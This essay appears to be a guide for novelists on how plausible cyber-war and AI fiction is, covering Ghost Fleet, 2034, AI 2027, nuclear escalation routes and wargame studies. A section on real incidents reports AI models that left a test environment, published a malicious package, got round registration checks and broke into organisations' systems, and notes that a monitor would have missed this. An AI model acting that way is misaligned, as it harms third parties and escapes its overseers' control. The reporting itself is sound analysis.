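Attackers need a way into the network, knowledge of the target system, control over when it breaks, and the ability to stay hidden until then. Russia had all four when it attacked the KA-SAT satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, the attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the network. They had entered through a badly configured remote-access system, and they knew which commands would overwrite the modems' memory.

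The attack worked, but its effects were limited, and Ukraine kept fighting using other communications. Operators in Germany also lost remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines, which was probably unintended. Viasat, the network's owner, sent out about 30,000 replacement modems.

A warship is harder to attack. Its weapons and engines may have no internet connection, so the attacker has to go through a supplier, a maintenance laptop or a flawed radio receiver. Ships of the same class may run different software, and the attacker has no destroyer to test the attack on. Malware that waits for a signal needs a way to receive it, even if the ship has switched off its radios. While it waits, a software update might delete it or a technician might find it. After the malware is first used, defenders know what to look for.

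These difficulties multiply when a plot needs every system to fail at once. Suppose China has planted separate malware in ten systems, and each piece has a generous 80 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, there is about an 11 per cent chance that all ten pieces will work, but a more than 99 per cent chance that at least five will. A story in which half the systems fail is therefore more plausible, and it may be more frightening, because the crew won't know which systems to trust.

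The calculation changes if all ten systems contain the same faulty part, because one flaw might then give an attacker access to all of them. This is the best technical argument for a master switch.

### The chips in *Ghost Fleet*

Singer and Cole came close to that argument with the sabotaged microchips in *Ghost Fleet*. Counterfeit parts can certainly get into the US military supply chain. In 2012 a Senate committee reported about 1,800 suspected cases there, and traced most of those it followed up to China. But the counterfeiters were selling old or substandard parts for money. A saboteur would have to know years ahead which chip would go into which weapon, hide the extra function from testers and find a way to trigger it.

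The defender would ground the affected aircraft, replace what it could and use equipment without the chips. Singer and Cole anticipate this response, and the navy in their novel brings old ships out of storage. They also have China's hackers attack the Pentagon's networks, as Discover notes, so the attack doesn't rely on the chips alone.

The chips do better on the half-the-time test than the device in *2034*, because a commander who knows that some missiles will fail, but not which ones, has to plan as though any of them might. It is less convincing that so many different weapons fail at once. Sabotage of one widely used radio chip would be easier to believe.

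### A breakthrough in *2054*, an acceleration in *AI 2027*

*2054* starts with an apparently healthy American president dying suddenly of a heart attack. According to Military.com's *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb*, the technologies in the book include remote gene editing, quantum computing and the Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence overtakes and merges with human intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the idea, is a central figure in the novel. Ackerman and Stavridis compare the pursuit of the Singularity to the wartime race for the atomic bomb.

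Remote gene editing is not a plausible murder weapon. Doctors can already edit patients' genes, but they do it by treating cells outside the body or by delivering the editing machinery into it, and nobody can edit genes from a distance. An assassin would also have to reach the right cells in one well-guarded person and cause a fatal effect on schedule.

The plot hardly needs it, though. In the novel, Americans split into "Truthers" and "Dreamers" because people suspect an assassination and no longer know what to believe. A natural heart attack and a convincing forged laboratory report could start the same conflict. Ackerman told Military.com that the book is about how these technologies affect a democracy's shared sense of what is real, and the forged report would fit that theme at least as well.

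The comparison with the atomic bomb is harder to fix. A bomb test is one event, after which one side has the weapon and the other doesn't. *AI 2027* depends on a more gradual process, in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which helps them more, and each generation arrives sooner than the last. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 50% faster in early 2026. By September 2027, the company is making a year's worth of progress every week.

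The best public evidence on this mechanism comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Growth in computing power hadn't sped up enough to explain the change, and METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

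In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a smaller speed-up for the year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz puts the real pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That comparison is loose because the scenario's multiplier applies to algorithmic research, while METR's main figure comes from test scores.

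METR's evidence also has gaps. The tests favour tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group that found a similar acceleration across the industry, warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those informal polls very little weight. People still direct the research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

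AI therefore does speed up research, but by much less than the later chapters of *AI 2027* require. If AI doubled the pace of research and no more, governments would have years to react, and OpenBrain's committee wouldn't have to decide so quickly. The plot depends on the acceleration continuing to grow. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident.

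The "defenders" in an AI story are the company's own staff, its rivals and governments, who can try to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked the leading companies to do so in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A story set after 2026 should include this argument and show it happening in public.

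A novelist who still wants a sudden breakthrough can also draw on METR's work. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A company can therefore make steady progress for a year and surprise everyone outside it by revealing the results all at once.

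### Models that broke into real systems

An AI that left its test environment and hacked a stranger's computer would have been fiction when Singer and Cole wrote *Ghost Fleet*. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September, added a fourth incident.

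All four happened during hacking exercises. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access and asked to find a secret on a target machine, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. The model tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

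This behaviour is very unlike that of the usual fictional AI. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no attempt to hide and no goal beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite good evidence that they were real. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

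The incidents are mixed evidence for *AI 2027*. Anthropic found no hidden aims in its models, so the incidents don't support the scenario's account of Agent-4's secret sabotage. They do support the idea that a capable system can do serious harm without its overseers noticing. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it took the model's written reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake. In a simulated replay, the company's later models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

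None of the four incidents involved a warship or a command network, but they are relevant to *2034* because they show that breaking into computer systems has become easier. Statistics on software flaws also suggest this. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to searches using AI.

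Attackers exploit a steady share of the flaws, about 1.4 per cent, so a doubling of the total means about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of fewer than 700. Other counts differ. The number of flaws that the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed as exploited rose only from 245 in 2025 to 283 by the time NDTV published *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them*. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found growth of almost 100 per cent in exploitation. A novelist can safely write that attacks have increased, but should be careful about saying by how much.

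Defenders use the same tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the count, thinks the best models currently favour defenders. But repairs are slower than discovery. According to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, companies fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws known to be under attack last year, and many still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical ones. If militaries repair their networks at a similar pace, most of the flaws each side had at the start of a one-week war would still be there at the end.

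This evidence makes several old premises more plausible: an AI agent as the hacker, an enemy already inside civilian networks, and AI research that speeds itself up. It doesn't make total control of a fleet or killing by remote gene editing any more plausible. A lasting cyber monopoly for one country looks even less likely than it did in 2021, because companies now sell much of the relevant capability, though not the strongest versions, to anyone who can pay.

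### Recurrent errors

An editor can spot most technical errors in a draft without technical training. For example, an editor can check whether only one side has cyber capabilities by counting scenes. If the enemy's hackers appear six times and the defender's never do, the author has probably forgotten that the defender has any. The author can fix this by adding a competent character on the losing side whose plan partly works.

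When a cyberattack in a story takes effect instantly, the writer usually shows this as a screen going dark when the plot requires it. Real failures are more confusing. A ship's position is slightly wrong, a password stops working, and two officers argue about whether they are under attack or need to restart a system. That argument takes up time in a crisis, and an author can build a scene around it.

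An easy way to tell whether a draft leaves out repairs is to search it for a technician. Nelson complains that *2034* says everyone who lived through the war remembers where they were when the power went out, then drops the subject. A later nationwide blackout, after Russia cuts the internet cables, gets a few short sentences about closed airports and panicking markets. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, crews restored it within about six hours, partly by closing circuit breakers by hand. A longer blackout is possible, but the author has to explain why crews can't restore the power in the same way.

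A fictional AI often has one name, one voice and one human motive, such as revenge or a wish to be free. Real models run as many copies, which may behave differently. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents stopped its attack after it identified the target as real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. Copies can also make the same mistake without conspiring. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. *AI 2027* correctly shows many copies of Agent-4 working at once, but it gives them a single purpose. That is possible, but the writer should support it as a separate premise.

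The last common error is to give AI only to the heroes, the villains and the laboratory. If minor characters such as the supply clerk, the local journalist and the president's speechwriter all work as they did in 2015, the author has imagined a powerful technology but left it out of ordinary jobs.

### What the novels of 2015 to 2021 missed

*Ghost Fleet* features lasers, 3D printing and drones, and *2034* features a secret Chinese device. *Burn-In* features an FBI agent's robot and comes closest to showing AI in ordinary life, since the agent's husband has lost his job as a lawyer to automation. None of the three plots depends on a general-purpose language model, a program that can draft a contract, explain a rash or look for a way into a server for different users.

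The novelists had little warning. OpenAI released GPT-3, the first large language model to attract wide attention, in June 2020, a month after *Burn-In* came out and nine months before *2034*. But the omission affects who has power in these stories. In *2034* a government invents the decisive technology and keeps it secret. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. The attackers used Anthropic's own commercial product, Claude, and the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. A realistic plot now needs a company that can notice the attack, cut off the customer and decide whom to tell.

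The novels also leave out AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and so omit a kind of failure that suits fiction about war. When the White House's screens go blank in *2034*, everyone there knows that something is wrong. A staff that relies on agents could face a worse problem, in which every system keeps running and the summaries arrive on time, but one is wrong because an agent ignored evidence that didn't fit its task.

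## Checking the route to war

Even if every machine in a plot works as described, the writer still has to explain how the first clash leads to a nuclear explosion. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, describes three ways this can happen in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026). Each route needs different scenes in a story and suggests a different remedy.

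### Three routes to nuclear use

Deliberate escalation is widening or intensifying a war on purpose, to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. For much of the Cold War, the United States planned to escalate to nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded western Europe, because its planners expected NATO's conventional forces to lose quickly. A government might also explode a single nuclear weapon to frighten the other side into backing down.

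Inadvertent escalation happens when the ordinary conduct of a conventional war leads someone to use nuclear weapons, though nobody planned to. Schneider takes her definition from the political scientist Barry Posen, who wrote in 1982 of nuclear use "arising out of the normal conduct of intense conventional conflict". Suppose American aircraft bomb a Chinese missile brigade to protect ships, and some of the brigade's missiles carry nuclear warheads. A Chinese leader mistakes the raid for the start of an attack on China's nuclear forces and orders the remaining missiles fired. The launch is deliberate, but neither side had planned it.

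Accidental use is a launch that no state chose, caused by a fault, a misunderstood order or a failed safeguard. It has never happened, so the examples are near misses. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes a famous one, which also comes up in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview with Schneider. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an American base mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, but an officer stopped them before take-off.

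A plot's route to war usually depends on whether anyone with authority decided to use the weapon, and why. If no one did, the use is accidental. If someone did, the escalation is inadvertent only if that person was reacting to a threat to nuclear forces that the enemy never meant to make, rather than trying to win or avoid losing.

Entanglement makes such unintended threats more likely. Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share satellites, networks or missiles, so that an attack on one threatens the other. During the Cold War, the few American satellites that watched for missile launches did little else, and both sides knew that attacking them would be extremely provocative. Now the same sensors and data centres may serve missile warning, conventional war and weather forecasting. James Acton, a nuclear specialist whom Schneider quotes, argues that China and the United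 States would both have strong reasons to attack these shared systems in a conventional war. Over several weeks, either side could lose much of its nuclear command and control, the systems leaders use to learn of an attack and order a launch, even though the enemy was only trying to win the conventional war.

Schneider warns on the Texas National Security Review podcast that scholars love the idea of inadvertent escalation but find it hard to prove. Novelists have a similar problem. Readers easily understand a president who decides to drop a bomb, but they have to follow two sets of mistaken beliefs to understand a war that neither side wanted.

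### The chain of events in *2034*

In *2034*, someone chooses nearly every step towards catastrophe, though the novel has a reputation as a story about great powers blundering into it. *The War We Dread* (Lynch and Morrison, 2022) compares the novel to *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the start of the First World War, and describes a war that "escalated far beyond anyone's original intentions".

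| Link | Who chooses it, and why | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Americans board the *Wen Rui*, a fishing vessel | China has set a trap to force a confrontation over the South China Sea | Deliberate by China, a blunder by the United States |
| Three American destroyers sink | China attacks after cutting their communications | Deliberate escalation |
| A second American fleet is lost | The president retaliates instead of backing down | Deliberate escalation by both sides |
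| Undersea internet cables go dead | Russia cuts them as a show of force | Deliberate, by a third country |
| Zhanjiang | The president has few conventional options left | Deliberate nuclear use |
| San Diego and Galveston | China retaliates to keep the Americans away from Taiwan | Deliberate nuclear use |
| Shanghai | The United States retaliates, and India fails to stop the last aircraft | Deliberate nuclear use |

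Russia's sabotage of the cables is the closest the plot comes to a war started by misunderstanding. According to American University's review, the sabotage sets off a nuclear exchange between two other countries. But even if Washington blamed the wrong country, it would still have chosen to respond to the loss of its internet with a nuclear weapon. Nobody mistakes a conventional attack for a nuclear one, and no weapon goes off because of a malfunction.

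Lynch and Morrison's phrase is still fair in one sense, because nobody in the novel wanted the whole war and China didn't expect it to go nuclear. But leaders who choose a step and misjudge how the other side will respond have miscalculated, which is different from escalating inadvertently. Lynch and Morrison themselves describe leaders who turn to nuclear weapons under pressure to win, with few other paths to victory, which is almost exactly the definition of deliberate escalation.

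The difference matters most to someone using the novel to argue for a policy. The president in *2034* needed an option other than surrender or a nuclear strike. In his review for Persuasion, Fukuyama recalls that Cold War strategists worked through cases such as a Soviet grab for Berlin or Hamburg. That work led to spending on conventional forces, so that NATO wouldn't have to escalate so quickly. *2034* supports the case for that kind of spending much more than the case for separating nuclear from conventional satellites, because shared satellites don't cause any of its nuclear strikes.

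Fukuyama also defends the step that many readers will doubt first, in which China sinks three American ships and kills thousands of sailors. Armchair strategists, he writes, would say that no Chinese leadership would do this, because it would start a general war. He finds the attack "frighteningly plausible", since fear of a general war would restrain the United States as well. Urban thinks it far-fetched that China would provoke a war on purpose, but Fukuyama has the better argument, because Japan made a similar bet in 1941. Its planners expected Americans to decide that fighting across the Pacific wasn't worth the losses, and were wrong. But Fukuyama's defence mostly covers the start of the war. The decision a sceptical reader most needs to understand is the first nuclear strike, and he explains it in one sentence, by saying that the president had few conventional options.

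Urban also checks the novel for three weaknesses that the British historian Lawrence Freedman found in this kind of fiction in *The Future of War* (2017). Authors want the good side to win, they prefer a knockout blow to the long war that usually follows, and they choose a sweeping thriller plot over focused analysis. She thinks *2034* avoids the first two but not the third. It certainly avoids the first, since both great powers lose. The second is less clear, because China's opening cyberattack is a knockout blow and both governments keep looking for another. As for the third, an Iranian prison, Russian saboteurs and the Indian air force take up pages that could have gone to the argument in the White House before Zhanjiang.

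Another complaint is that the novel leaves out many of the nuclear forces on both sides. Lynch and Morrison object that a newcomer might think carrier groups fight wars without armies or air forces. The US Air Force operates the country's nuclear bombers and the missiles in silos. After the loss of San Diego and Galveston, a president's advisers would ask about those missiles, and Chinese leaders would try to guess whether she was about to launch them. A nuclear war in a novel is much easier to keep limited if most of the weapons are never mentioned. This omission could do harm because, as Lynch and Morrison point out, leaders who believe a nuclear war can stay limited may be more willing to start one.

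### What 580 players did

A common theory is that a government afraid of losing control of its nuclear weapons will use them first. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested this with a war game played by 580 people in 115 teams. Venues included the US Naval War College and Stanford, as well as sites in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Most players were senior professionals, and 71 per cent were American.

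Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of an invented country, Our State, whose nuclear-armed neighbour, Other State, was equally strong. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The teams chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan for each crisis. The players then answered surveys about their reasons.

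The researchers varied only two facts. Some teams had only an "exploit", a way to hack Other State's nuclear command and control and prevent a launch. Some had only a "vulnerability", meaning that Other State could do the same to them. The others had both or neither. The cards described both hacks in nearly the same words, as very likely to work but for an unknown length of time.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis | Hacked enemy nuclear command, second crisis |
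|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | Had no exploit |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | Had no exploit |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9 per cent did in the second. Fear of being hacked made players more cautious. Among players with only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said it led to nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their own weapons would work, which gave them a reason not to start a nuclear war. One player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive".

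The teams that could hack the enemy were the dangerous ones, trusting their own exploit more than the card justified and playing down the risk that the enemy could hack them too. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second crisis. Confidence in hacking was also associated with counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce campaign, 20 relied on hacking alone, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four did not use it.

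Real exploits are less reliable than the players assumed. In The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*, Schneider says that an attack that worked two hours ago may fail by the time someone orders it, because networks keep changing. The scholars Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue that a state with such a temporary advantage has a reason to attack before the advantage disappears.

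Vulnerability was also dangerous because some teams, to make sure they could still retaliate, let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or automated the launch. In the first crisis, one team ordered local commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful hack of its command network, and told Other State it had done so. Such orders make it less tempting to launch early, but they leave less time and fewer people to catch a mistake.

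The percentages are only a rough guide, because an average condition had fewer than 30 teams, so 21 per cent is about six teams. The two countries were also exactly equal, and nobody played the enemy. The researchers made the hack much more powerful than a real one is likely to be. This strengthens the finding about fear, because even the threat of an almost ideal cyberweapon didn't lead vulnerable teams to strike first, but it makes the results for teams with an exploit harder to apply to a real crisis.

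The president in *2034* is in much the same position as the teams with only a vulnerability, none of which used nuclear weapons, except that she has just lost 37 warships. In the games Cancian and Heginbotham ran, the clearest danger came from a side that was losing, so the president is more believable if she acts because she is losing than because she fears hackers. These results also suggest that China, which has the miraculous cyberweapon, is the side likely to target the other's nuclear forces, a danger the novel hardly uses.

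### Networks and false data

According to Schneider, most studies still conclude that cyberattacks make nuclear war more likely. Page Stoutland and Samantha Pitts-Kiefer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, warned in 2018 of false alarms, unauthorised launches and governments losing confidence in their own deterrent. The wargame doesn't resolve Acton's argument about shared systems either. Its players read on a card that they were vulnerable, whereas governments in a long war might lose one radar or satellite after another without knowing whether the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack.

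In her 2026 paper, Schneider tries to explain when each side of this debate is right. She starts from percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks break apart. The internet has so many small nodes and alternative paths that it can lose many of them and keep working. A network with a few large hubs is cheaper to run and easier to control, but losing one hub can bring down the rest.

She combines this with entanglement to get four cases. If a nuclear network has a few large hubs and is separate from conventional forces, an attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect to do lasting damage, which favours deliberate escalation. If conventional forces share those hubs, the hubs become attractive targets in a conventional war, and inadvertent escalation is the main risk. If the forces share many small nodes, the network is harder to disable but so complicated that accidents become the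 main worry. A network of many small nodes that serves only nuclear forces is the most resilient, but also the most expensive and least efficient.

Modern warning systems combine these types. They have many sensors, so hacking one achieves little, but the sensors send their data to a few processing centres. Schneider thinks the most dangerous attack on such a centre would leave it running but alter its data. Officers who found false information in the system might stop trusting all of it while nuclear forces were on alert and local commanders had authority to launch.

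Schneider hasn't tested these hypotheses the way she tested fear of hacking. The attacks would be hard to carry out, since some require physical access to cables on the enemy's territory. She also notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. The paper says that cyberattack is more likely to lead to inadvertent or accidental use, but in the podcast she says deliberate escalation is empirically the most likely route. A writer can reasonably choose any of these three routes, but a character who gets an alarming message should normally doubt it first.

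### AI models as leaders and advisers

Researchers have also put language models in charge of invented nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent action and told only that model that the change was an accident.

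At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model made a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. By Payne's main account, accidents caused the other two, although some of his footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's choices. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation turned them into all-out war.

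The game's rules explain some of the escalation. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One of the two leaders that the models played was "unpredictable", with a high tolerance for risk. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The results show how these models played a game that rewarded escalation, not how a government would behave.

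A much larger study found far less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied which real country was making the decision, and asked eight models every resulting question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could choose to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. They chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but it was almost always the threat. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers.

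GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but almost never in the benchmark. A game gives a model many chances to escalate and an opponent who is escalating too, whereas each benchmark question stands alone. Both rates depend on the design of the study, so a novelist can't cite either as evidence of what "AI would do" in general.

The benchmark's most useful result for fiction may be how often the models changed their answers. Five answers to the same question about escalation all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the differences between countries may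 reflect real differences in policy. A story could have an officer ask an AI adviser the same question twice, get two different answers and have to decide which one to show the president.

Neither study shows how states behave. Governments are made up of people who argue, consult allies and would die in the war. The benchmark left out options such as sending private messages and asking for more information, and it had no human answers for comparison. The more modest warning in The Record's interview is that a model can usually answer as people would but still occasionally use nuclear weapons early.

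According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans rather than AI will control the use of nuclear weapons. Those promises don't specify how much the person deciding will know or how long they will have to decide.

### Two fictional wars over Taiwan

James Johnson, a scholar at the University of Aberdeen, wrote two short scenarios for his academic article *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (2024). He wanted to challenge the idea that nuclear weapons make small wars safer because neither side would dare to let them escalate. He imagines a crisis in which people approve every major attack and still reach nuclear war in about an hour and a half.

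In the first, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel at 06:30. China and the United States each have an AI system that advises their leaders. The American system detects Chinese missile launchers moving and recommends a show of force, so the White House sends a bomber. The Chinese system interprets the American activity as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons. At 07:55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike to make China stop.

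Johnson presents this as unintentional escalation, and the early misreadings fit that description. But the final step, a nuclear strike meant to force an enemy to give in, is deliberate, as is the strike on Zhanjiang. The scenario also contains mistakes that editing should have caught. It dates the nuclear exchange to 12 December 2030 but then describes it happening on 14 June, and it gives Taiwan's president a fourth term when the constitution allows two in a row.

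The second scenario is more useful. During a Chinese invasion, drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier. The United States sends a bomber to make a limited conventional strike on Yulin, a naval base on Hainan island that also houses China's nuclear missile submarines. Beijing concludes that the Americans are trying to destroy its submarine deterrent. It attacks American bases in Japan and Guam, and explodes a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii as a warning. The warning is still a deliberate attempt at coercion, but it results from the kind of misunderstanding that Posen described.

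Johnson acknowledges that nobody can prove such a story false, that writers tend to share the assumptions of their own defence establishment, and that they often treat new technology as magic. He says the scenarios illustrate rather than predict, but he also concludes that they support his theory. That goes too far, because he decided how they would end. The scenarios are useful because they set out each step towards war, so readers can identify which one they don't believe.

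### Rewriting Zhanjiang

The strike on Zhanjiang is the best step in *2034* to rewrite, because it is the first use of nuclear weapons and the president plainly chooses it. In the rewritten version, the United States has still lost its ships, Chinese forces are still closing in on Taiwan, and the president still wants to slow them down, but she refuses to use a nuclear weapon. Her advisers suggest targeting a radio station outside Zhanjiang that is used to direct the invasion fleet.

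The Americans don't know that the station also carries orders to China's missile submarines. A week earlier, Chinese technicians found American malware in the submarine command's network. It was there to track ordinary attack submarines, but China's leaders feared it had a more dangerous purpose. They gave the submarine commander authority to retaliate if he lost contact with Beijing during a nuclear attack, as some of the wargame teams did.

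| | Sees | Believes | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 02:00 | A radio station directing the invasion fleet | Destroying it will delay the landing and kill few people | Fires conventional cruise missiles from a submarine |
| Submarine commander, 02:40 | The station has gone silent, a week after the malware turned up | The Americans may be cutting off his submarines, or this may be an ordinary raid | Waits, and tries to reach Beijing through the backup station |
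| Washington, 02:50 | Orders to the fleet now coming from the backup station | The first strike worked, and one more will finish the job | Fires at the backup station |
| Submarine commander, 03:25 | Both stations silent, Beijing unreachable and more missiles on radar | A nuclear attack has begun, and his submarines are next | Uses his emergency transmitter to order one nuclear missile at Guam |
| Washington, 03:50 | A nuclear explosion on Guam | China has answered a conventional raid with a nuclear weapon to scare the United States off | Begins planning a nuclear reply |

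The commander gives an order, so this isn't accidental use, but he wouldn't have fired if he had known what the Americans were aiming at. He isn't trying to win the war or avoid losing it. China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but he thinks the war is already nuclear. The US Navy is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, so by 2034 he may have no way to tell from radar whether an incoming cruise missile is nuclear or conventional.

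His caution matters, because the wargames and the history of false alarms suggest that most people would hesitate. He does, and while he is waiting the Americans destroy the backup station for an ordinary military reason. Its destruction gives him the second piece of evidence he was looking for. The American reply would also rest on a mistake, because Washington interprets one officer's order as a threat from Beijing.

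The rewrite needs one more scene before the first missile is fired. In it, an American planner points to the backup station on a map and asks what else it is used for. Somebody says they can find out by morning, and the president says that is too late.

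## Keeping a vivid story from passing for a forecast

The rewritten Zhanjiang strike is easier to believe than a bare statement that a conventional raid on China could end in nuclear war, because everyone in it has a reason to act. It is also much less likely, because each detail that makes it believable is another thing that has to happen. The rewrite requires a radio station that serves two fleets, malware that turned up a week earlier and a commander who can't reach Beijing, while the bare statement comes true if any raid leads to nuclear war in any way.

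### Why detail convinces people

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. This is the conjunction rule of probability theory, written P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in a 1983 paper how easily people judge a specific claim to be more probable than a general one that includes it. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Critics argue that the students may have taken "probable" to mean something like "fits the description".

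That objection has less force against another experiment in the paper, which is also closer to war fiction. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a subsequent suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The average answers were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Each analyst saw only one version, and a novel's readers likewise see only the detailed one.

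### Ten steps and thirty routes

A plot can be unlikely even when a reader agrees that every step in it is likely. If it needs ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent, as with the ten pieces of malware. At 90 per cent a step it would be 35 per cent, and at 70 per cent only 3.

Each step's probability has to be conditional, meaning that it assumes all the earlier steps have happened. Countries at war are far more likely to attack each other's satellites than countries at peace, so a critic who uses the peacetime figure will get an overall probability that is much too low. Splitting one step into five shouldn't change the overall probability, because the five conditional probabilities should multiply to the original one. If it falls, the new figures are too low or the old one was too high.

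The ending of a story can be much more likely than the story itself. Suppose thirty routes lead to the same disaster, each with a 1 per cent chance, and no two can happen together. The chance of the disaster is then 30 per cent. If the routes can overlap, the chance is lower, because adding them counts some futures more than once. A critic who shows that one story is improbable has shown very little about how likely its ending is.

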